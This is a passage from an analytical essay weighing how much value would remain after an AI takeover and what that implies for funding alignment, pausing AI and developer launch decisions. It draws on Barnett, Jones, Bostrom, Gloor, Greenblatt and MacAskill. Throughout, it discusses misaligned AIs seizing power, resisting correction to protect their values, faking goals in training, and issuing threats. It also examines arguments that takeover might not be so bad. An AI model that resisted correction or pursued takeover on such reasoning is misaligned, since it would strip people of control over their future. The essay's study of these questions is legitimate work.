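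The stakes are also much smaller on this view, as Bostrom noted in 2003. Barnett argues that preventing extinction doesn't automatically outrank work on aging or factory farming, because the people now alive will die anyway unless someone finds a way to extend life. Alignment could therefore no longer be the top priority, even if takeovers left nothing of value.

There is still a strong case for spending a lot on alignment. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses the official US value of $10 million per life. At that value, removing a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per American. In his main example, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone about a decade from now, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent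 of GDP every year until then, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them, where the risk was too small or money did too little to reduce it.

These percentages are rough because nobody knows how far money reduces the risk. But the calculation gives no weight to future generations or AIs, so the percentages don't depend on v.

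### The human species

Someone might instead think that humanity's continued existence matters in itself, beyond its value to individual people. Barnett says that someone with this view would accept a 100-year delay to a cure for aging, even though billions of people would die as a result, if the delay made extinction one percentage point less likely.

On the species view, a takeover that wipes out humanity is as bad as an asteroid that does, whatever civilization comes afterwards. A takeover that spares some humans is harder to judge. If only survival counts and half of takeovers leave a lasting human population, a percentage point of takeover risk matters half as much as a point of extinction risk. It would matter more than that to people who also want humanity to govern itself.

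Barnett rejects the view as speciesist, because it rules out in advance that an AI civilization could be as valuable as a human one. He compares it with two others, and his best guesses come to this:

| Moral view | Value of alignment | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Unclear, perhaps about neutral | Unclear, perhaps about neutral if the purpose is alignment |
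| Preserving the human species | Clearly positive in nearly every case | Clearly positive if AI is more than a negligible threat to the species |
| People alive now or soon | Clearly positive in nearly every case | Probably negative if the risk of extinction, or something as bad, is below one in three |

Barnett finds total utilitarianism and the present-people view the most convincing. This is a large part of why he supports alignment work but generally opposes pausing AI.

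On the present-people view, alignment research that takes no extra time reduces a danger to people alive today. Delaying AI might reduce the same danger, but anyone who dies during the delay misses whatever aligned AI would have done for their health. These deaths count for little on the other two views, because a few years hardly matter to a species or a civilization that could last for billions of years.

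### Growth against extinction risk

Barnett's figure of one in three comes from an earlier model by Jones. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but has a fixed chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

(annual risk of extinction) × (value of a year of life) < (annual growth)

In the United States, a year of life is worth about 6 years of consumption, because people value it at around $250,000 and consume around $40,000 a year. If the annual risk is 1 percent, a person who spends another year with the AI loses the equivalent of 6 percent of a year's consumption and gains 10 percent. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop using the AI once it is worth 10.

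How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth. With risk aversion of 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same satisfaction. With risk aversion of 2 or more, satisfaction has an upper limit.

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
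|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Even with logarithmic utility, the one-in-three figure is sensitive to the assumed annual risk. If that risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the first year's loss is equivalent to 12 percent of consumption and the gain is only 10 percent, so society should never switch the AI on. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

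His richer model replaces the annual risk with a single gamble at launch, and AI may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

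With risk aversion of 2 or more, longer life justifies far more risk than unlimited wealth does. Jones assumes a death rate of 1 percent a year and a net discount rate of another 1 percent, so a future that continues like the present is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years of life now. Halving the death rate raises that to 1/0.015, or 67 years. With a 25 percent chance of losing those 67 years, the expected value is 50 again, so people could accept that much risk for the longer life alone.

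Barnett's threshold of one in three therefore depends on assuming either logarithmic utility or a large gain in lifespan. Jones finds logarithmic utility unappealing in the extreme case, where it would justify almost any gamble for infinite consumption. So the case against delay depends mostly on whether AI would greatly extend lives and whether people could get the same treatments without AI.

Jones assigns no value to an AI civilization. Someone who assigned it some value would accept more risk, because less would be lost if the gamble failed. The highest acceptable risk would be Jones's figure of 4.9 percent divided by 1 − v/h, where v/h is the residual ratio. A ratio of 50 percent would double the acceptable risk to 9.8 percent. On the present-people view, the residual value is zero, so the figure stays at 4.9 percent.

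*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies the same trade-off with several kinds of AI takeover, including one by a benevolent AI that makes humans enormously rich. It finds that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and would often prefer never to build such AI if some risk remained. As in Jones's model, the planner's choice can change if satisfaction from consumption has no upper limit, but the planner would still pay a remarkable amount for safety.

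### How long to wait

Jones compares using AI with not using it, but people could also use it later, when it is safer. Tom Houlden (2024) added this option in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*. A 2025 correction to his code showed that some pauses are worthwhile.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) examines the timing in more detail, considering only people who already exist. Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, they have 1,400 if it keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If AI would add only 20 years, the limit is 33 percent. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the year before it, the 97 percent limit falls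 to about 44 percent.

If safety improves over time, waiting can beat both options. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays, without discounting:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after someone has built the system, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore suggests moving quickly towards the capability and pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Astronomical Waste*, by contrast, he counted everyone who might ever live and put safety far ahead of speed.

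The model probably exaggerates the cost of short delays. It recommends waiting until the risk of launching has fallen to

(a − b)/(a + s)

where a is a person's yearly chance of dying without AI, b is the chance after a successful launch and s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets a at 2.5 percent, which gives an average of 40 more years. But he also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people alive today are still far from old age. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, his figure for a means launching at a risk of 19 percent, while 0.8 percent means waiting until it is about 6 percent. Starting from 20 percent, the best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years, or somewhat less because the death rate rises as people age. So on the present-people view, even a fairly long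 delay may be worthwhile if it makes AI much safer.

Bostrom adds that people might accept an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, perhaps 100 percent, because it might not kill everyone. The residual value here consists entirely of what happens to the survivors. He also notes that the risk in his formula could stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch certain to kill half of humanity would then count the same as an even chance of killing everyone, though most people would probably judge them differently.

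Bostrom thinks giving priority to people who are old, ill or poor would favor shorter delays, because they have less to lose from an early launch and more to gain. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving development underground or into the military, and says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Häggström finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

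In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit and others objected that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, and said he did not endorse the present-people view as the whole of ethics. The objection is a good one, because if people alive now strongly prefer that humanity continue, extinction harms them in a way that life expectancy doesn't measure, and the present-people view moves closer to the species view. One reply was that falling birth rates and weak action on climate change suggest most people don't care much about distant generations.

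### When v is below zero

If takeover futures contain enough suffering, v is negative. The gain from preventing a takeover is then more than h, and the gain from preventing extinction shrinks. With h at 0.5 and a 30 percent chance that humanity later loses control, the gains per unit of probability are:

| v | Preventing takeover | Preventing extinction | Takeover prevention relative to extinction prevention |
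|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.275 | 2.7 |
| −1 | 1.50 | 0.05 | 30 |

If v fell below about −1.17, preventing extinction would make the long-run future worse on average, because the people saved might later lose control to an AI that causes great suffering.

If h is negative too, the residual ratio is no longer useful, and only the difference h − v correctly measures the gain from preventing a takeover. For example, if h is −0.1 and v is −0.3, preventing a takeover gains 0.2 because the human future is less bad, but the ratio is 3, which would normally mean that alignment does harm.

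In the LessWrong thread that Neyman started in 2024, a commenter, apparently Wei Dai, challenged the guess, apparently Greenblatt's, that control by misaligned AI would have some positive value. Dai's best guess was that its expected value was negative, partly because he gives some weight to views that focus on suffering. He also thought the worst possible experiences might be far more bad than the best ones are good.

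Greenblatt considered the best and worst possible experiences roughly balanced, with the worst perhaps five times as bad as the best are good for the same amount of computation. Even at that ratio, an AI civilization that devoted 4 percent of its resources to the best experiences and 1 percent to the worst would score 0.04 − 0.05, or −0.01. But Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect AIs to want extreme suffering. He expected most of their futures to be nearly worthless and some to be good. He thought any suffering that arose as a by-product would be much milder than the worst possible.

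Dai also worried about threats. A misaligned AI might compete with better civilizations to manipulate vulnerable AIs elsewhere, including ones it could never physically reach. Civilizations might also rush to commit to threats before others could commit to ignoring them. Greenblatt replied that carrying out threats wastes resources. He doubted that extortion would claim more than 5 percent of usable resources and guessed that the gains from trade would be larger, though he called himself wildly uncertain about both. Neither had much evidence, but they identified why motives matter to v. Neglect could make v moderately negative, while a very negative v probably requires someone with a motive for causing suffering.

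### Why preventing suffering can favor alignment over survival

Lukas Gloor, who works on reducing future suffering, has asked what people should prioritize if they care more about preventing terrible lives than creating wonderful ones. His main concern is s-risks, events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale. He roughly estimates that preventing them becomes the top priority for people who give extreme suffering at least 100 times the weight of extreme happiness.

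Gloor argues that preventing extinction is an unpromising goal for people with such views, because if humanity dies out, it can't spread suffering through space. He thinks a large nuclear or biological catastrophe would have an 80 to 90 percent chance of only delaying space settlement, so preventing such catastrophes makes settlement 10 to 20 percent more likely. A civilization that rebuilt itself might be crueler than ours, which counts in favor of prevention, but he tentatively concludes that this doesn't outweigh the added risk of spreading suffering. He doesn't want anyone to make extinction more likely, and recommends cooperating with people who care about survival.

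Misaligned AI is different because it would probably settle space itself. Even without a goal of causing suffering, it might run huge numbers of minds as workers, simulate the history of evolution for research, or fight other AIs. An aligned AI that gave weight to suffering would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid it. Gloor therefore ranks alignment above preventing extinction.

He cautions that an AI with almost the right goals could be worse than one with unrelated goals. An AI told to create as many happy minds as possible might get happiness slightly wrong and create miserable ones. Its makers might also lock in a definition of suffering that leaves out some digital minds. And if an AI cares about people, a rival can threaten to torture them. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gave another example, in which powerful people align AI to themselves and keep everyone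 else in permanent servitude.

Suppose that a misaligned AI causes 10 units of suffering, an aligned one 1 unit and a near miss 100. If a share m of the takeovers that alignment work prevents become near misses, the work reduces suffering by

10 − (1 − m) − 100m = 9 − 99m

This is negative if m is above 9 percent. For someone who also counts 100 units of happiness in the aligned future, the gain is 109 − 199m, so the work does harm only if m is above 55 percent. Near misses are therefore a far bigger problem for people who count only suffering.

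Gloor judged that alignment work would be roughly neutral or slightly positive for such people if researchers ignored this danger, and strongly positive if they took care to avoid it. He favored building AIs that accept correction and putting off any attempt to give an AI a complete set of human values. He also thought careful, cooperative AI policy was good on nearly every view.

### Deciding between the views

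If a donor is unsure which of these views is right and takes each view's stakes at face value, total utilitarianism will almost always determine the choice, because eight billion lives are negligible compared with the number that could exist in the future. In a reply on LessWrong, Bostrom suggests using a "moral parliament" instead, in which the present-people view is one caucus among several. In a simple version, each view gets influence in proportion to how likely the donor thinks it is to be right, regardless of how much is at stake under that view.

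Suppose the donor is choosing between an alignment project, a pause that would prevent as many takeovers, and a rival project. The alignment project would score 1 on every view if takeovers left no value. She thinks v/h is 50 percent for total utilitarians and −50 percent for people who give suffering extra weight. For simplicity, she assumes that a takeover would kill everyone and that the rival scores 0.6 on every view. On the present-people view, she expects the deaths during the pause to outweigh the benefit.

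| View | Her confidence in it | Alignment | Pause | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | 40% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| People alive now | 30% | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| The human species | 20% | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Extra weight on suffering | 10% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Weighted average | | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.6 |

If she were certain of total utilitarianism, she would choose the rival. Given her actual uncertainty, she should choose alignment, because residual value halves alignment's worth on only one of the four views. The pause comes last only because people would die waiting for it to end. If the alignment project were careless about near misses and scored −1 on the suffering view, which she considers only 10 percent likely to be true, its average would fall to 0.6, level with the rival.

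## What people do differently because of it

The most direct response is to try to increase the value that would be left after an AI takeover. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill separates three aims that safety researchers often pursue together: giving AI the goal of doing good, getting it to let people correct it, and control, which means preventing it from doing harm even if it tries. If correction and control fail, the AI's own values determine what happens next.

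An AI that cared somewhat about people might take power without violence, leave humans a self-governing society on Earth, and keep the resources beyond the solar system for itself. MacAskill imagines the AI using those resources for something as worthless as paperclips, for simulations in which it tortures its enemies, or for a strange civilization that flourishes on its own terms. AIs' values would also matter if a pandemic killed everyone and left AIs running.

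If takeover has probability p, raising v by a small amount gains p times that amount. The present level of v makes no difference to this gain, but it does affect the comparison with alignment. With h at 0.5, raising v by 0.01 compares with cutting the risk of takeover as follows:

| p | Present v | Gain from raising v by 0.01 | Cut in takeover risk that gains as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.4 percentage points |
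| 20% | 0.40 | 0.002 | 2 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.009 | 2 percentage points |
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.009 | 9 percentage points |

So the people with most reason to do this work are those who expect takeover, including those who think it would leave almost nothing.

What counts as an improvement depends on the moral view. Leaving people a pleasant Earth would save nearly everything that matters on the present-people view, but would barely change v for a total utilitarian, because Earth is a small part of what an AI could use. A total utilitarian may do more good by ruling out the worst cases. Suppose 2 percent of takeovers lead to large-scale torture and score −1. Training that raised the score of those futures to 0 would raise v by 0.02, as much as adding a 4 percent chance of a civilization half as good as the best feasible one.

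### Whether fallback goals would survive

Fallback goals matter only in AIs that take over, and training has already failed at least once in those AIs. Suppose the probability of takeover is 20 percent, and a takeover would leave a value of 0.25 if the AI had good fallback goals and 0.05 if it didn't. If half the AIs that take over have good fallback goals, the expected gain is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.02. If training instills those goals in half of all AIs but in only a tenth of those that take over, the expected gain is 0.004.

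Whether an AI would keep its fallback goals depends on how alignment fails. If it behaved well in training only to protect other goals, it would have faked the fallback goals too, but if it learned most of what its developers meant to teach except to defer to them, it might keep the rest. Researchers could look for evidence by training current systems to resist correction and checking which of their other values remain.

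*What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* looks for the smallest set of values that would lead a superintelligent AI to build a future reliably good for animals. It argues that developers are more likely to succeed with a few general values than with many specific ones. It also warns that current training compresses and distorts what developers try to teach, so an AI might treat something they meant to be settled as open to its own judgement.

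MacAskill would rather give AIs a good way of reasoning about ethics than a finished list of values. Such an AI would want to do whatever is good while being unsure what that is. He argues that this is easier to get right, because a slightly wrong method of reasoning might correct itself, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values would probably try to keep them. The argument is plausible, but it works only if careful reasoning would lead an AI without empathy to much the same conclusions.

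He doubts that companies will build AIs of this kind. They want models that make predictable moral judgements and avoid controversy, and they have little reason to spend money on futures in which people have lost control. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the values the company wants its Claude models to have, treats animal welfare as one value among many to weigh. This guidance is useful for an assistant but leaves open what the same model would do about factory farming if nobody could overrule it.

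### Competition with alignment

Giving an AI strong values conflicts with getting it to accept correction, as MacAskill acknowledges. An AI with firm moral convictions has a reason to resist people who want to change them. Suppose the chance of takeover, p, is 20 percent, the value of a future without takeover, h, is 0.5, and a training method doubles the value left after takeover, v, from 0.05 to 0.10. If the method leaves p unchanged, it raises expected value by 0.01. Each percentage point it adds to p lowers expected value by 0.004, so the method does harm if it adds more than 2.5 points. For someone who puts p at 90 percent, the same method would be worthwhile even if it made takeover certain.

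The method looks better if it also improves the futures humans control. MacAskill expects leaders to rely heavily on AI advice, and says we would rather have a president whose advisers had moral character than one surrounded by yes-men. If better advice raised h by 0.01, the method could add about 4.4 points of risk before it did more harm than good.

Much of the research on AI character would be the same whether its purpose was to improve AI advisers or to make a takeover less bad, and this overlap makes it easier to fund. Few people want to fund research on what an AI would do after a takeover that killed them, but customers and governments care about the character of the AIs they use. According to *New interview with Will MacAskill*, he now concentrates on "model character" because the ethics and personality of AI agents will increasingly shape how the economy and society work. Forethought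 points to work by Lukas Finnveden on which personality traits developers can influence and which dispositions people should prefer in a misaligned AI.

Some methods might both lower p and raise v. MacAskill suggests making AIs "modest", for example by giving them goals they can almost fully satisfy with few resources. A modest AI would gain little from seizing power. If it did so anyway, it could use most of what it took to benefit others even if it were only slightly kind, as in the argument from wealth. This seems more promising than teaching an AI strong convictions, though nobody has shown that an AI that had already turned against its makers would still be modest.

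Greenblatt disagrees with Barnett about how much value a takeover would leave, but he also sees a case for influencing the AIs that seize power. In the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, he called this "extremely leveraged" even under Barnett's assumptions. He still thought keeping humans in control was more valuable, because they could later create AIs with better values.

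### Moving effort elsewhere

Some people respond to the value left after an AI takeover by moving their support from AI safety to other causes. Vasco Grilo gave 97 percent of his 2023 donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk. In April 2024 he wrote in an open forum thread, *Where are you donating this year, and why?* (Lizka, 2023), that he would now choose animal welfare charities instead. One reason was that he strongly agreed with Barnett that losing control to sentient AI isn't obviously bad. He added that humans have wiped out many less powerful species, arguably without putting the future at risk.

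Someone could use the phrase "not obviously bad" whether they think the residual ratio, v/h, is 30 percent or 100 percent. By the break-even rule, a ratio of 30 percent justifies the move only if alignment would otherwise do less than about 1.4 times as much good as animal charities.

For a total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's figures for the size of the future, alignment's lead over the charities is probably enormous, since the charities mostly help animals that are alive now or will be soon. If alignment led by a factor of 1,000, v/h would have to be above 99.9 percent for the charities to come out ahead. Residual value alone could hardly have changed Grilo's mind, and he doesn't say it did. He also cites criticism of the mathematics behind existential risk estimates, and he thinks saving lives in normal times does more for the long run than saving them in catastrophes. If he is right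 on both points, alignment's lead may be small enough for a moderate v to matter.

He also gives reasons to donate less to a fund that works on many existential risks, but these don't make alignment less important. He considers the risk of extinction from wars, asteroids and volcanoes astronomically low. Even if a nuclear, volcanic or impact winter did kill everyone, he thinks there is only about a 0.05 percent chance that Earth would never fully recover.

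Someone who shares his concern for animals can still work on AI safety. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you’re AI-pilled?*, written for people who expect advanced AI to transform the world, makes a case for animal-focused safety work. If such work taught AIs to take animal suffering seriously, and this raised both v and h by 0.01, the expected value of the future would rise by 0.01 regardless of who ended up in control. With p at 20 percent, raising v alone by 0.01 would add only a fifth as much. According to the essay, people in AI safety have already thought more about what superintelligence would mean for animals than the animal movement has, so this work may be less neglected than it looks.

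Barnett has another reason to doubt that more effort is needed, at least on regulation. He expects society to respond strongly to AI without any push from effective altruists, and thinks it usually regulates new technology too much. If he is right, alignment is less neglected and has a smaller lead over other causes. But the argument applies better to campaigns for regulation than to technical research, which worried governments may still not fund.

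Greenblatt drew a different conclusion from Barnett's assumptions. If Greenblatt thought that humans and unaligned AIs would both waste most of the future's value, he would want to campaign for people to hand most resources to a carefully designed AI with broadly reasonable moral views. Suppose v and h are both 0.05 and such a successor would be worth 0.5. Alignment that only kept humans in charge would add no value. Raising the chance of the handover by one percentage point would add 0.0045, the same as cutting takeover risk by one point when v is 0.05 and h is 0.5. So someone who agrees with Barnett about v/h may still have good reason to work on AI, though Greenblatt suspects that political power would then matter more than technical skill.

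MacAskill recommends a mixed portfolio, with substantial work both on avoiding catastrophe and on improving the futures that follow. His case doesn't depend on an AI takeover leaving much value, though if it left more, some money would move within the portfolio.

One person can't divide a career as easily as a foundation divides a budget, and MacAskill says personal fit will often decide which field someone should choose. Suppose alignment does twice as much good as the alternative for an average worker, and a particular researcher is three times as productive in alignment. She does six times as much good there, so she should switch only if v/h is above 83 percent. For people with a strong advantage in either field, plausible disagreements about v will rarely change the choice.

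He also suggests that many people build up skills or savings until the newer fields have more for them to do. This advice is risky for anyone who wants to raise v, because an AI could take over before they have done anything to influence it.

### Putting human control first

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, give no weight to the value left after an AI takeover in their stated position. On 30 November 2026 they published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which gives human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable it becomes. Their central commitment is that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). As worded, the commitment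 makes no exception for an AI that would use the future well.

They also argue that alignment might not be enough, since "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They want AI companies to agree on a limit to how far their systems may surpass people, and to raise it as safety methods and human abilities improve.

Let n be the value of a future in which nobody ever builds superintelligence. If the only alternative is a certain loss of control, the commitment is right for the long run when n is greater than v. That depends on what people could do without superintelligence. If they could still settle space with weaker AI, n might be close to h, and the commitment could be right even if v were fairly high. But if they stayed on Earth forever, a total utilitarian would consider n tiny, because one planet supports about one ten-trillionth as many people as the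 Virgo Supercluster could, on Bostrom's figures for biological humans. A takeover that left a millionth of the value of the best feasible future would then be better than never building superintelligence.

The commitment is easier to justify on other moral views. Someone who gives great weight to humanity's right to govern itself can accept it whatever v is. So can someone who cares mostly about people alive now, if losing control would probably kill them. A total utilitarian can also accept it if they think that v is negative or that there is a low limit to how good the future can be.

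In practice, developers will probably face a risk of losing control instead of a certainty. Building superintelligence is then better than never building it if

p < (h − n)/(h − v)

If h is 0.5 and n is 0.2, the highest acceptable risk is 60 percent when v is 0, 75 percent when v is 0.1, and 50 percent when v is −0.1. Since n is greater than v in all three cases, people who agree with Altman and Brockman's commitment could still disagree about a launch. To decide, they would need an estimate of v or a moral reason to ignore it.

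The position also depends on whether stopping is possible. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because costs were falling, more developers were joining, and prevention would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. Someone can believe this and still prefer that nobody build it. But if one company refuses and a less careful rival goes ahead, the world gets the rival's future rather than n. With v at 0.1 and h at 0.5, if the rival raised the risk of takeover from 30 to 40 percent, the refusal would lower expected value by 0.04. That may be why Altman and Brockman want every leading company to make the same commitment.

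### Acting on a mistaken estimate

A developer who wrongly accepts a takeover can't reverse it, whereas a donor who wrongly gives up on alignment can come back to it next year, and other donors may fill the gap in the meantime. The permanence of a takeover is a reason to learn more first if waiting is possible, and to check whether the people estimating v tend to err in one direction. It isn't by itself a reason to lower v, because an expected value already includes the bad outcomes.

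When several developers decide separately whether to launch, even unbiased errors about v are dangerous. Suppose v is 0.05 and most developers know it. With h at 0.5 and n at 0.2, they would refuse to launch if the risk of takeover were above 67 percent. Another developer mistakenly puts v at 0.25. Because this is higher than n, that developer would launch even if takeover were certain. One launch is enough to expose everyone to the risk, so the developer with the most optimistic estimate may decide the outcome, even if the average estimate is accurate.

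Developers also have an interest in believing that v is high, because caution slows them down. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. A company would find such a delay harder to justify if it believed that most of the future's value would survive an AI takeover.

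The commentary in AI Frontiers that objects to utilitarians guiding AI development says most utilitarians in the field favor the total version of the theory. This doesn't establish how many people at AI companies are utilitarians, or how many of them think v is high. OpenAI's stated position would rule out accepting a takeover on these grounds, but a public commitment is weak evidence of what a company would do under pressure from competitors.

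People who work on alignment have the opposite interest. Greenblatt said he might be biased because he works in the field. Later in the discussion of *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argued that anyone making hugely consequential decisions based on weak intuitions should be very cautious. He was addressing people who are confident that unaligned AIs would be worse than humans, but the advice applies equally to a developer who uses his essay to justify accepting more risk. Too much caution also does harm, and on the present-people view the harm is severe if the delay is long. But people can end a delay when they learn that it was unnecessary.

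Fallback goals could make developers more overconfident. In the earlier example, doubling v from 0.05 to 0.10 offset at most 2.5 extra percentage points of takeover risk. A developer who treated an AI's good character as insurance might accept 5 or 10 extra points. The work on fallback goals would then have done harm, even if the AI kept every intended value.
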